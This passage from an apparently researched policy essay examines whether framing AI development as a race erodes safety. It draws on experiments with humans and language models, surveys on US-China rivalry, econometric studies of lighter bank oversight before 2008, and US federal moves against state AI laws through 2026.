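At a maximum risk of 10%, playing unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the best choice is to do the same as the rival, so a player's beliefs about the rival matter. At 60%, playing safe is better only if the player thinks the rival is at least 68% likely to play safe, while at 90% a likelihood of 3% is enough.

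On average, participants played unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were equally careful. A prediction that people who chose riskier gambles in a separate measure of risk appetite would play unsafe more often also failed. The 56% in the 90% group is hard to explain by beliefs alone, since a player who saw even a small chance that their rival would play safe would prefer to play safe too. Some people may have just wanted to win, or may have paid more attention to the income from each round than to a setback at the end.

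Players did seem to respond to each other. The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, roughly the difference between a 50% chance and a 70% chance. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after their main predictions had failed, and two people in a pair may behave alike without copying each other. When the analysis allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking, as the researchers had planned in advance, the effect on a player who had just played safe falls from a factor of about 1.9 to about 1.3 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is also fragile, because its statistical significance depends on whether the analysis includes each player's opening move.

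Every participant read the same story about technological supremacy, so the experiment can't show whether the story made anyone less careful. To find out, researchers would have to give a comparison group the same payoffs but a different description, such as two laboratories working on a new material, with no mention of a race. Tests that vary the description of an AI race are rare, and the closest one used a language model.

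### Language models playing the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's game. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 56% for the human participants. People's play varied widely, while most of the models each kept to a few patterns.

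In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was given the same rules through eight different stories. Across 768 races, changing the story shifted the share of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points compared with an abstract version. This is weak evidence about how stories change strategy, for two reasons. The model answered with the letters P and Q, and the stories made a difference only when P stood for safe. It also failed a comprehension test, updating the state of the race correctly only 12.5% of the time.

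Assigned personalities had a much larger effect. Replacing the most cautious description of a company's executive with the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 points, depending on the model. In people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play. The models probably treated the description as an instruction, which is different from drawing conclusions about a rival from the name of a game.

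Results from other games are similarly uneven. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models cooperated almost every time in a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the payoffs, when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect. This stopped when the moves were renamed Circle and Square. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), researchers redescribed a game about contributing to a shared pot as a "community project initiative". Llama-3.3-70B gave about 94% of its tokens either way, but with o1-mini the share of free riders fell from 69% to 46%. The paper reports no significant change in core behavior, though a drop that large would be a large effect in most human experiments. These results matter to anyone planning to give a model strategic decisions, but they are poor evidence of how a company's directors would react to a speech.

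### Survey experiments on rivalry with China

Surveys can reach far more people than laboratory games, but they measure opinions, which people can express without consequences. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, reports an American survey experiment in which every respondent first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short article. One version urged the United States to stay ahead of China and had little effect on respondents' views. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and it reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27%. A third combined a similar warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all, and also had little effect.

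Everyone in this experiment, including the comparison group, read about an arms race, so it tested the effect of messages about the race rather than the effect of the race itself. The one clear effect was toward restraint. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a much smaller pilot, provides weak evidence of a similar effect. About half of its 42 participants first considered a crisis between the United States and China, which changed how likely they thought cooperation was (p = 0.04). With so few participants, all from one online channel, the result could easily be due to chance.

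A randomized experiment in China found an effect in the other direction. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded internet users of competition between the US and China in AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, and the reminders made them more willing to share their personal data. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing that talk of national rivalry makes people give up a protection. But these were individuals deciding about their own privacy, and patriotism would explain the result as well as any belief about what Americans were doing.

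Messages unrelated to rivalry can also change support for rules. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* that good news about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulating AI. A government that wants lighter oversight may therefore gain as much from talking about benefits as from talking about a race.

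Polls suggest that the public sees no great conflict between leading in AI and being careful. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. Yet in an April 2026 poll, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to compare policies whose features varied at random. On average, they favored safety over innovation, although the result for China alone was not statistically significant.

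### How talk of a race could thin safety margins

If a contest's name changes behaviour by changing what players expect of each other, a government could lower safety spending without making any developer care less about safety. Suppose two developers face the payoffs in the 60% row of the table, and each is 75% sure that the other will be careful. Playing safe is then worth 45.6 on average and playing unsafe 43.3, so both play safe. Suppose a minister then announces that the country is in a race it must win, and each developer's confidence in the other drops to 60%, although the technology and the rules are the same. Playing safe is now worth 37.6 and playing unsafe 40.1, so both cut their safety margins, and each takes the other's cut as proof that its fears were right.

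This can happen even if a developer doesn't believe the minister, as long as it thinks that its rival might, or that its rival expects the developer to. Governments could affect each other in the same way, as in the earlier example of two countries with eight mobile firms.

However, the effect depends on the payoffs. In the 10% row, developers cut safety whatever they believe, so talk of a race doesn't change their behaviour, and only a change in the rules or the risks would help. In the 90% row, a speech would have to destroy nearly all trust to make any difference. Talk matters most between these two cases, and nobody knows which row best describes AI development.

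The remedy also depends on how the effect works. If talk of a race makes developers distrust each other, evidence that rivals are being careful could undo the damage, provided developers believe it, but such evidence would do little good if the talk makes them want to win at any cost. A rival's promise to be careful may not be enough to convince them. *A Public Dilemma* studied a television show on which pairs of contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for large sums. Players who promised to cooperate were more likely to do so, but their opponents' choices showed no relation to those promises. Outside inspection of a rival's safety work would probably reassure developers more than a public commitment.

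### From the laboratory to the boardroom

The stakes in most of these experiments were tiny. Contestants on the television show cooperated 40% of the time, so large sums do not eliminate cooperation, but the show did not vary the name of the game. Most of the other players were students or people recruited online, who decided alone and within minutes. The Israeli pilots at least suggest that names can influence people outside universities. A company's board has advisers, legal duties and months to think, and it already knows that it has competitors, so it may learn very little from another speech about a race.

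The laboratory races also left out the people a real failure would harm, since only the winner lost earnings after a setback. Real developers might be more careful than the players out of concern for outsiders, or less careful because they might be able to pass losses on to others.

Outside the laboratory, governments rarely change only how they describe a contest. An official who talks about a race may also be signaling lighter inspections or faster approvals. If a developer then cuts testing, it is hard to tell whether it is reacting to the description or to the lighter oversight it expects.

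Participants in the AI race experiment saw their rival's latest choice after every round, so they could quickly correct a mistaken belief. AI developers see each other's releases but little of the testing behind them, so they may rely more on what others say about the contest, which makes the laboratory results more worrying.

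## Statistical studies of lighter oversight and bank risk

Banks under a lenient supervisor may be riskier because of the leniency, or because risky banks sought out lenient supervision. To separate the two explanations, economists look for cases in which something other than a bank's condition determined how closely a supervisor watched it. There were several such cases in the United States before 2008, because banks that lent to the same people in the same town often answered to different agencies.

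Most of these studies measure loan quality or supervisors' ratings, and few measure capital ratios. But loans also have safety margins, such as the borrower's down payment. If house prices fell 20%, selling the house would repay the loan of a borrower who put down 25%, but not of one who put down 5%.

### The 2004 rule that freed national banks from state lending laws

Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, studied a decision that exempted some mortgage lenders from state law but not their competitors. North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending in 1999, and 20 states and the District of Columbia had such laws by January 2007. These laws targeted practices such as lending without regard to whether the borrower could repay, charging exorbitant fees and penalizing early repayment. A 1994 federal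 law already covered the most expensive loans, but its thresholds were so high that it reached only about 1% of subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit records.

In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a rule that overrode state limits on the terms of those banks' loans. State-chartered banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey the state limits. Overriding state law with federal law or a federal agency's rule is called preemption, and recent proposals would use it against state AI laws.

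The OCC's motives are debatable. In *On Preemption and Visitorial Powers* (2004), the OCC complained that the spread of state and local laws raised banks' costs, which banks would have to absorb, pass on to customers or avoid by dropping products and lending less. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) describes the rule as an effort to increase home ownership. The OCC's dependence on fees from national banks gave it another possible motive. Loan records can be used to measure the rule's effect on lending, but not to determine which of these motives mattered.

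Much of the evidence concerns prepayment penalties, which are charges for paying off a mortgage early, usually by refinancing it. Without a penalty, borrowers whose credit improves will soon refinance into a cheaper loan, and the lender keeps the rest. The penalty makes it profitable to offer loans with low initial rates, or loans whose early payments don't cover the interest, so that the debt grows. Prepayment penalties were also the one loan feature that the state laws consistently restricted.

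The invented figures below show how the comparisons work. They give the share of new loans with a prepayment penalty.

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| National banks, states with a predatory-lending law | 25% | 45% | +20 |
| Other lenders, states with a law | 30% | 35% | +5 |
| National banks, states without a law | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Other lenders, states without a law | 30% | 36% | +6 |

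National banks in states with a law increased their use of penalties by 20 points, but penalties were spreading everywhere. Subtracting the change at other lenders in the same states leaves 15 points. That estimate would still be too high if national banks were increasing their use of penalties faster than other lenders for an unrelated reason. States without a law provide a check because the rule lifted no restrictions there. In those states, the increase at national banks was still 4 points larger than at other lenders, which lowers the estimate to 11. Comparing only national banks across the two groups of states gives 10.

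Di Maggio and colleagues had records of nearly 7 million loans from 2002 to 2005. They compared loans made in the same county in the same month, so that a local housing boom would affect both groups equally. Relative to other lenders in states with a law, national banks increased the share of their loans with a prepayment penalty by about 15 percentage points and made the penalty period about four months longer. Around 30% of all loans in the sample had such a penalty. National banks also became about 10 points more likely to write a penalty that would have broken the state law, which is hard to attribute to anything except the rule. Their borrowers had credit scores about 41 points lower, on a scale from 300 to 850, and had borrowed about 6% more relative to the value of their homes.

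When the comparison includes states without a law, the fall in credit scores shrinks from 41 points to about 10, so most of the larger figure probably reflects a shift toward weaker borrowers at national banks everywhere. The effect on prepayment penalties also shrinks but remains statistically significant. In a separate test, the researchers matched each national-bank loan to a similar loan from another lender in the same postal area and quarter, and found an effect of 18 points. The matched loans showed no sign of diverging in the quarters before the rule.

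The records cover mortgages that lenders packaged and sold to private investors, so they leave out loans that banks kept. They also omit the size of the penalties and the fees borrowers paid.

### How lenders still bound by state law responded

These lenders had a reason to compete with the national banks for the weakest borrowers instead of specialising in safer customers. New Century, a subprime lender, warned its investors that national banks exempt from the state laws might "be able to capture market share from us".

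Where national banks had only a small share of the local market before the rule, other lenders hardly changed what they offered. In the two-thirds of counties where national banks were stronger, other lenders increased their interest-only loans by about 5 percentage points and their adjustable-rate loans by about 6 points. They also made more loans that put off repayment of the debt. They did not significantly increase their use of prepayment penalties, which state law still restricted. Their loans in counties with more competition from national banks also became about 3.5% more likely to default, and the increase was concentrated in loans with complex terms.

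This evidence comes closest of the statistical work to showing how relief for some firms reduces the safety margins of others. It is less secure than the evidence on national banks themselves, because market shares were not assigned at random. Counties where national banks were strong tended to have fewer people and more room to build. Di Maggio and colleagues still found the effect after matching these counties to similar ones in states without a law, but matching accounts only for measured differences.

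The main estimate uses these same rivals as the comparison group, so their response could also bias it. If the rivals took more risk too, the estimate understates the rule's effect on national banks. If national banks instead took the rivals' riskiest customers, the rivals' remaining loans would look safer and the estimate would overstate the effect. The researchers think understatement is more likely, because the rivals' loans became riskier even after adjusting for who the borrowers were.

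*The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements* (Whalen, 2004) offers some evidence that the rule did not put state banks at a disadvantage. Shares in smaller state banking companies tended to gain value around the OCC's announcements, and their gains typically did not differ significantly from those of similar national companies. The working paper came from the agency that issued the rule, which is a reason for caution, but the result is compatible with the later loan data. Share prices reflect expected profits, so investors had no reason to mark down state banks' shares if they expected those banks to protect their profits by selling riskier loans.

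The figures above come from the 2015 draft. The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), compares national banks in states with a law to national banks in states without one, as in the last step of the invented example. National banks' use of prepayment penalties still rose significantly, and rivals still responded with riskier terms that state law did not restrict. The article adds that rivals attracted borrowers to these more profitable loans with teaser rates, which start low and rise later. The draft's title and abstract used the phrase "race to the bottom", but the published title and abstract do not. In the draft, the phrase referred to lenders matching each other's loan terms, not to governments matching each other's rules.

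In the draft, Di Maggio and colleagues estimated that the rule's direct effect on national banks explains only about 10% of the rise in the use of these loan features, a figure that people who blame the crisis on the rule seldom mention. The response of rivals would add to that share. But as defenders of the rule point out, lenders outside the OCC's supervision made most subprime loans, and many of those lenders worked in states that had no predatory-lending law to override.

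### From riskier loans to house prices

Di Maggio and Kermani used the same rule to measure how the extra lending affected local economies. In states with a predatory-lending law, they compared the tenth of counties where national banks had been strongest with the tenth where they had been weakest, and made the same comparison in other states as a check. The rule increased annual lending by about 11% from 2004 to 2006. As a result, house prices grew about 3.3 percentage points a year faster, or roughly 10% in total. Employment in businesses that depend on local customers rose by about 2%, but the affected counties then had a sharper bust.

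To rule out hidden differences between distant places, they also looked only at neighborhoods within 10 miles of a border between a state with a law and one without. The effects on lending and house prices were slightly smaller there but still clear.

During the boom, the rule lowered the late-payment rate by about 30%, because borrowers in difficulty could borrow more or refinance. During the recession, it raised the rate by a similar proportion. Anyone who judged the rule by its results in 2006 would have concluded that lighter oversight had made lending safer. The bank with 4 in capital similarly outperforms the bank with 10 until the loss arrives, but here even the direct measure of loan trouble was misleading.

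Di Maggio and Kermani also tried to extend their results to the whole country, but this part is much weaker. They estimate that easier credit explains between 17% and 30% of the boom and bust in house prices. They assume that their local results apply everywhere, and they treat nearly all the growth in subprime and similar loans, about $140 billion between 2003 and 2005, as a change in lenders' willingness to lend. But the OCC's rule was only one of many reasons for lenders to become more willing. In their introduction, they attribute 20–30% of the rise in house prices to lending that resulted from the rule. The calculation doesn't support this, because it never separates the rule's share of the $140 billion from the rest.

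### Banks that changed supervisors

The 2004 rule changed the law while banks mostly kept their existing charters. Rezende instead studied banks that switched between state and national charters. Supervisors rate each bank from 1 (no concern) to 5 (needs immediate attention), and a rating of 1 or 2 means the bank is fundamentally sound. A bank rated 3 or worse faces more frequent inspections, often higher fees, and possibly orders to raise capital or change its practices, so a bank near the cutoff between 2 and 3 has a lot to gain from a more generous examiner.

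About a third of banks rated 3 that kept their charters received a better rating at the next examination. Among those that switched, roughly two-thirds of banks leaving a national charter and half of those leaving a state charter were upgraded. Supervisory guidance says that a bank's rating should stay in place when it switches, so upgrades should have been rare.

New supervisors may have turned away the weakest applicants, so Rezende used supervisors' fees, which gave banks a reason to switch that had nothing to do with their health. New York's fees, for example, jump at $50 million of assets. A New York bank with $51 million is almost the same as one with $49 million, but it pays noticeably more to the state and has more reason to take a national charter. If banks that switch because of fees also get better ratings afterward, the move itself is the likely cause.

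Rezende could not use the fees banks actually paid, because badly rated banks often pay more. He instead calculated what each bank would have paid if fees depended only on its size, and adjusted separately for any smooth effect of size on ratings. A typical increase in the fee gap raised the yearly rate of switching from national to state charters from 1.6% to 2.2%, and from state to national charters from 0.3% to 0.9%.

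With the fees included, the estimated chance of a rating of 3 or worse fell from 12% to almost zero for national banks that switched, and from 14% to almost zero for state banks. In a simpler analysis without fees, it fell to 5% and 4%, respectively. The size of the larger effect is somewhat doubtful. Rezende acknowledges that most of the difference between the two sets of estimates comes from the form of the statistical model, and that the fees mainly make the results more precise. He also had to apply states' 2013 fee schedules to the whole period from 1993 to 2012. The simpler estimates are still large, and in the model with fees, banks that switched appear to have been, if anything, worse than they looked on paper. Careful selection by the new supervisor would produce the opposite result.

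The leniency did not extend to banks with the top rating of 1, which were less likely to keep that rating if they switched supervisors. New supervisors seem to have moved newcomers' ratings toward 2, which helped weak banks and slightly hurt the best ones.

If new supervisors rated newcomers too generously, those banks should later have failed more often than others with the same rating. Rezende tested this on banks that switched supervisors between 2003 and 2006. Among banks rated 1 at the end of 2006, those that had switched failed by 2012 at about three times the rate of those that had not. Among banks rated 2, the failure rate was about 50% higher for those that had switched. Over a longer period, and adjusting for ratings and other characteristics, a recent switch raised the yearly chance of failure from 0.27% to 0.74%.

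Without the adjustment for ratings, the difference in failures is not statistically significant. The evidence that switchers were riskier than their ratings suggested is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were riskier than other banks overall. A rating that is too favorable still reduces the safety margin, because ratings determine how often inspectors return and when they intervene. Rezende cautions that these findings do not show that switching causes failure.

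This evidence also does not show that supervisors were lenient on purpose. Vineyard Bank took a national charter in 2006 with a rating of 2 and failed in 2009. An OCC official later said that the agency had not known what the previous supervisors had done to address the bank's problems. Silverton Bank moved to a national charter in 2007 and also kept a 2, although the OCC's own examiners had found significant weaknesses. It then went 17 months between full examinations, when the limit was 12, and was rated 5 at the next one. Lost information and delay can help a weak bank as much as a supervisor's desire for its fees can. Better sharing of files would fix the loss of information but do little about the desire for fees.

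Rosen (2005), in *Switching Primary Federal Regulators*, took a more favorable view of switching regulators. He looked at banks from 1977 to 2003 and found that the early switches mostly followed new policies, such as the easing of the ban on interstate banking. Later, banks usually switched because they merged with a bank that had a different kind of charter. Few seem to have switched to escape a strict examiner. Rosen found that banks that switched after 1991 were more likely to fail, but he argued that they may already have differed from other banks.

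Rosen's and Rezende's findings can both be right, because a bank that switches supervisors for reasons other than leniency may still get a better rating from the new one. Rezende's method relies on banks that switched to save on fees, so it provides less evidence about banks that switched to escape strict oversight, as Colonial may have done. His main sample also includes only banks with up to $500 million of assets, so it leaves out the largest ones.

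### Two supervisors taking turns at the same bank

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) avoided the problem of banks choosing their supervisors. At many state-chartered banks, a state agency and a federal one (the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) take turns as examiner on a fixed schedule, using the same rating scale. The bank can't decide whose turn it is, so a steady difference between the two sets of ratings must come from the supervisors.

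Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits when a federal agency was in charge. Changing examiners does not itself make loans go bad, so part of the increase in reported bad loans must have come from banks reporting losses more honestly. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they received in the crisis.

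State supervisors can reasonably reply that they know the local economy, and that an examiner who downgrades every bank in a struggling region may make its troubles worse by discouraging loans that would have been repaid. Agarwal and colleagues found some support for this, since state and federal agencies gave different weight to local conditions. Differences in resources also seemed to matter, and there was no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of later jobs at banks. The higher failure rates count against the supervisors' reply, but they come from comparing states that may differ in other ways. The rotation proves that state and federal supervisors disagreed, but it is much weaker evidence about who was right.

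These results also don't fit neatly with Rezende's. If state supervisors were simply softer, a bank that left state supervision for a national charter should have received a worse rating, but he found that ratings improved whichever way banks switched. Most likely, the rotation study measured leniency toward every bank an agency supervises, while Rezende measured leniency toward newcomers. The federal examiners in the rotation also came from agencies other than the OCC.

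Di Maggio and colleagues cite the rotation study to argue that banks had a reason to leave federal supervision, and that switching therefore could not have exaggerated their results. But they also mention that JP Morgan and HSBC moved from state to national supervision in 2004, the year the OCC issued its rule. They count both as national banks throughout to keep the moves from distorting the comparison. The timing suggests that a large mortgage lender might accept a tougher examiner in exchange for freedom from state laws, though it doesn't prove that this is why the two banks moved. A study of examiners' ratings alone would miss that trade.

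### Strict rules at home and lax lending abroad

Regulatory relief attracted risk within the United States, but strict rules can also push risk into other countries. Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013), in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, examined lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks facing tighter restrictions on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad. Higher minimum capital requirements at home were also associated with lower standards abroad, but more weakly.

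Opponents of strict rules can cite this result. If a government tightens its rules and its banks take risks abroad instead, the world may be no safer. The government may still have to rescue a bank whose foreign loans go bad, because losses abroad reduce the same capital as losses at home.

The same result is also an argument for a common minimum standard that all competitors must meet. The risk moved because lending standards could differ between countries, and the host countries received risks that their voters had not chosen. Relaxing the home country's rules would bring some of the risk back without reducing the total. Ongena and colleagues also found that the association was stronger where home supervision was less effective, so a home supervisor that properly examines a bank's foreign lending might prevent much of the shift.

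Lax lending abroad was associated not only with strict regulation at home but also with low barriers to entry there, which expose banks to more competition. A plausible explanation for all three findings is that anything that reduces profits at home, whether regulation or competition, makes risky business elsewhere more tempting.

The study's design is weaker than those of the American studies because no sudden change in the rules divided similar banks into two groups, and countries with strict rules differ from others in many ways. It also measured lending standards in foreign markets, not each bank's total risk, so strict rules might have reduced risk at home by more than they increased it abroad.

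### Did countries with lighter rules have worse banks?

If light national rules were a major cause of the crisis, banks from countries with light rules should have lost more. Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The Credit Crisis around the Globe*, compared the share returns of large banks in many countries from July 2007 to December 2008. Differences in national regulation mostly did not predict which banks did badly, but large banks from countries with more restrictions on banks' activities did better and cut their lending less.

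The way banks had funded themselves did predict losses. Banks with less leverage before the crisis did better, and those that relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets did worse. Banks with especially high returns just before the crisis also did worse, as did banks with the most shareholder-friendly boards. These last two results would be expected if the high returns came from thin safety margins and shareholders approved of them. Beltratti and Stulz's evidence therefore supports the view that safety margins mattered, but gives little support to the view that national rules determined them.

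This is a serious problem for the view that competition between financial centres caused the crisis, but it is not decisive. Measures of national regulation mostly record the rules, while light-touch regulation was largely about how supervisors applied them. Two countries with identical capital rules would look the same on these measures even if only one had examiners who challenged banks. Share prices also measure what shareholders lost, so a rescue that spared shareholders would make a reckless bank look better than it was.

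The remaining reason is that competition can make countries' rules alike. Suppose that ten countries would each set a capital requirement of 10% if banks could not leave, but competition drives all of them down to 6%. A comparison of the ten would find no relationship between rules and losses because the rules would be the same, even though competition had reduced every bank's safety margin. Cross-country studies can detect the damage only if some countries do not compete. Supporters of the theory also cannot cite the lack of a visible difference as evidence for it, even though the theory predicts that result.

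### Securitisation, house prices and low interest rates

Many economists attribute the lending boom mainly to causes other than regulatory competition. One explanation is securitisation, in which lenders bundle loans and sell them to investors. A lender that will soon sell a loan has less reason to care whether the borrower can repay it. Another is that rising house prices hid bad lending, because struggling borrowers could sell their homes or refinance. A third is that low interest rates made large debts affordable and led investors to seek higher returns.

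Low interest rates are the easiest to separate from the effect of the 2004 rule because they were the same on both sides of a state border. They can't explain why lending grew faster on the side where the rule had overridden a state law. But they might have affected large and small lenders differently, and national banks tended to be large. That is one reason Di Maggio and colleagues also used states without such a law as a check.

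The effect of securitisation is harder to separate from that of the rule, because the rule worked partly through securitisation. Credit-rating agencies had demanded extra protection for investors when a bundle might contain loans that broke a state's predatory-lending law. Once state laws no longer applied to national banks, their loans became easier to sell, and the banks were about 5% more likely to sell them. The increase was larger for loans to people with heavy debts relative to their incomes. Earlier work by Keys and others, which Di Maggio and Kermani discuss, found that lenders screened borrowers more carefully when strict enforcement of state laws in Georgia and New Jersey made loans harder to securitise.

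Adjusting for house prices creates a similar problem. Di Maggio and colleagues found that their results on defaults held when they compared areas with similar falls in house prices, so worse housing busts in competitive counties cannot be the whole explanation. But if the rule contributed to the boom and the bust, as the county study indicates, the adjustment removes part of the effect they were trying to measure.

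Because the causes worked together, their shares of the blame don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose a bank made a loan only because the OCC had lifted a state ban and an investor was ready to buy the loan. Removing either condition would have prevented the loan, so each explains all of it. Favara and Imbs studied a different deregulation, which let banks expand across state lines, and attribute between a third and a half of the rise in American house prices from 1994 to 2005 to expanding mortgage credit. Because the effects may overlap, adding that figure to the 17–30% from the 2004 rule would not show that deregulation caused most of the boom. Adelino and others also present evidence that middle-class borrowers with good credit played a significant part in the mortgage crisis, and a rule about predatory loans to risky borrowers can directly explain little of that.

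### Why the local effects do not add up to a crisis

There is good evidence that lighter oversight changed lending and ratings. National banks wrote more loans with prepayment penalties after the 2004 rule, weak banks tended to get better ratings when they changed supervisors, and different examiners rated the same bank differently. Each result comes from comparing similar banks or similar places, which cancels out anything that affected both sides equally. The studies therefore cannot measure the crisis as a whole. If a general belief in self-correcting markets had relaxed every supervisor in the country by the same amount, these methods would not have detected it.

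Local estimates can also overstate the national effect. Some of the loans that national banks made after 2004 replaced loans that a local rival would have made. A county where national banks were strong might have drawn buyers or construction jobs from the next county, so part of its boom was that county's loss. The spread of risky terms to rivals has the opposite effect, lowering local estimates relative to the national effect. No study has measured all of these effects together.

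Even a perfect estimate of deregulation's effects would not show how much of the deregulation competition between regulators caused. Measuring that would require knowing what rules the OCC would have issued if no bank could have given up a national charter, and how London would have supervised its banks if none could have moved to New York. The formal models can produce an estimate only after someone chooses numbers for how mobile banks are and how much each regulator values growth.

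## How governments and companies present light AI regulation as speed

The OCC's reasons for its 2004 rule are debatable. The motive is easier to document with AI, because governments that favor light regulation often say openly that they want their companies to stay ahead of foreign ones. It is less clear how much oversight they have removed.

President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office in January 2025. Among other things, that order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. The White House called such requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Trump's January 23 order set the goal of "global AI dominance" and called for an action plan to reach it.

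The following month Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and their surveillance. In July the White House published its plan, *Winning the Race*. The legal scholar Abiri, who has collected many of these statements, notes that the administration explicitly tied deregulation to outpacing China. The plan advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money, but it also called for government testing of advanced models for national-security risks.

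Ending the reporting duty did reduce oversight, which benefited frontier developers in particular. But the federal government had little else to cut, because Congress had never passed a comprehensive AI law. Most of the new binding rules came from the states, and officials soon used the same argument against those rules.

### The attempt to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose an AI arms race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

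Trump then sought a similar result without Congress. In an order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that American companies could win a "race with adversaries for supremacy" only if they were free of "cumbersome regulation". He complained that fifty sets of rules were hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some state laws reached beyond the state's borders. He also accused states of forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models. The only law he named was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic accidents or misuse.

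The order relies on pressure because a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most burdensome ones, and states with listed laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies had to consider giving grants only to states that promised not to enforce such laws. Trump also asked two federal regulators to consider overriding state rules on what developers must disclose and what their models may output.

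He also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. The advisers could add other exemptions, but the order does not exempt laws on testing frontier models, such as those in California and New York.

The dispute is still unsettled a year later. EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, when Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, but thinks the election results could lead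 to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. But Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the bill would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

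The draft separates the case for a single national standard from the case for light regulation, which Trump's order combines. Complaints about inconsistent state laws support a single standard, but they don't show that it should be "minimally burdensome". If developers had to pass one demanding federal audit instead of complying with different state laws, they would have consistent rules but no lighter oversight. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without replacing their laws with a federal safety standard.

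### The appeal to the G20 and the president's changing statements

At a G20 ministers' meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, American officials urged other governments to take a hands-off approach to AI and avoid setting up new bodies to oversee it, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The ministers then adopted the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), under which governments should reserve new regulation for problems that existing law can't handle and consider what people lose when they adopt a technology late or not at all. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 members had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

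The agreed text is milder than the American appeal. Countries keep their own policies, and the exemptions it recommends are for supervised trials with risk management. The G20 ministers' accompanying statement refers to "sector-specific, risk-based approaches", which leaves room for substantial regulation.

Asking every country to regulate lightly makes more sense as a way to help American companies sell abroad than as a way to gain a national advantage, since no country gets ahead if they all loosen their rules together. Companies must follow the rules of the countries where they sell, and nearly all the biggest AI companies are American. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Reuters that the progress of Chinese models had made the administration more eager to keep the world "within the American tech ecosystem".

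Trump's position on AI regulation wavered that autumn. In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. The next day Trump blamed "negative forces" for such warnings and said "whoever wins AI wins", but allowed that some regulation might be necessary, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). On September 24 he said he expected no progress on guardrails at his summit with President Xi Jinping and that China also wanted to leave things as they were, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

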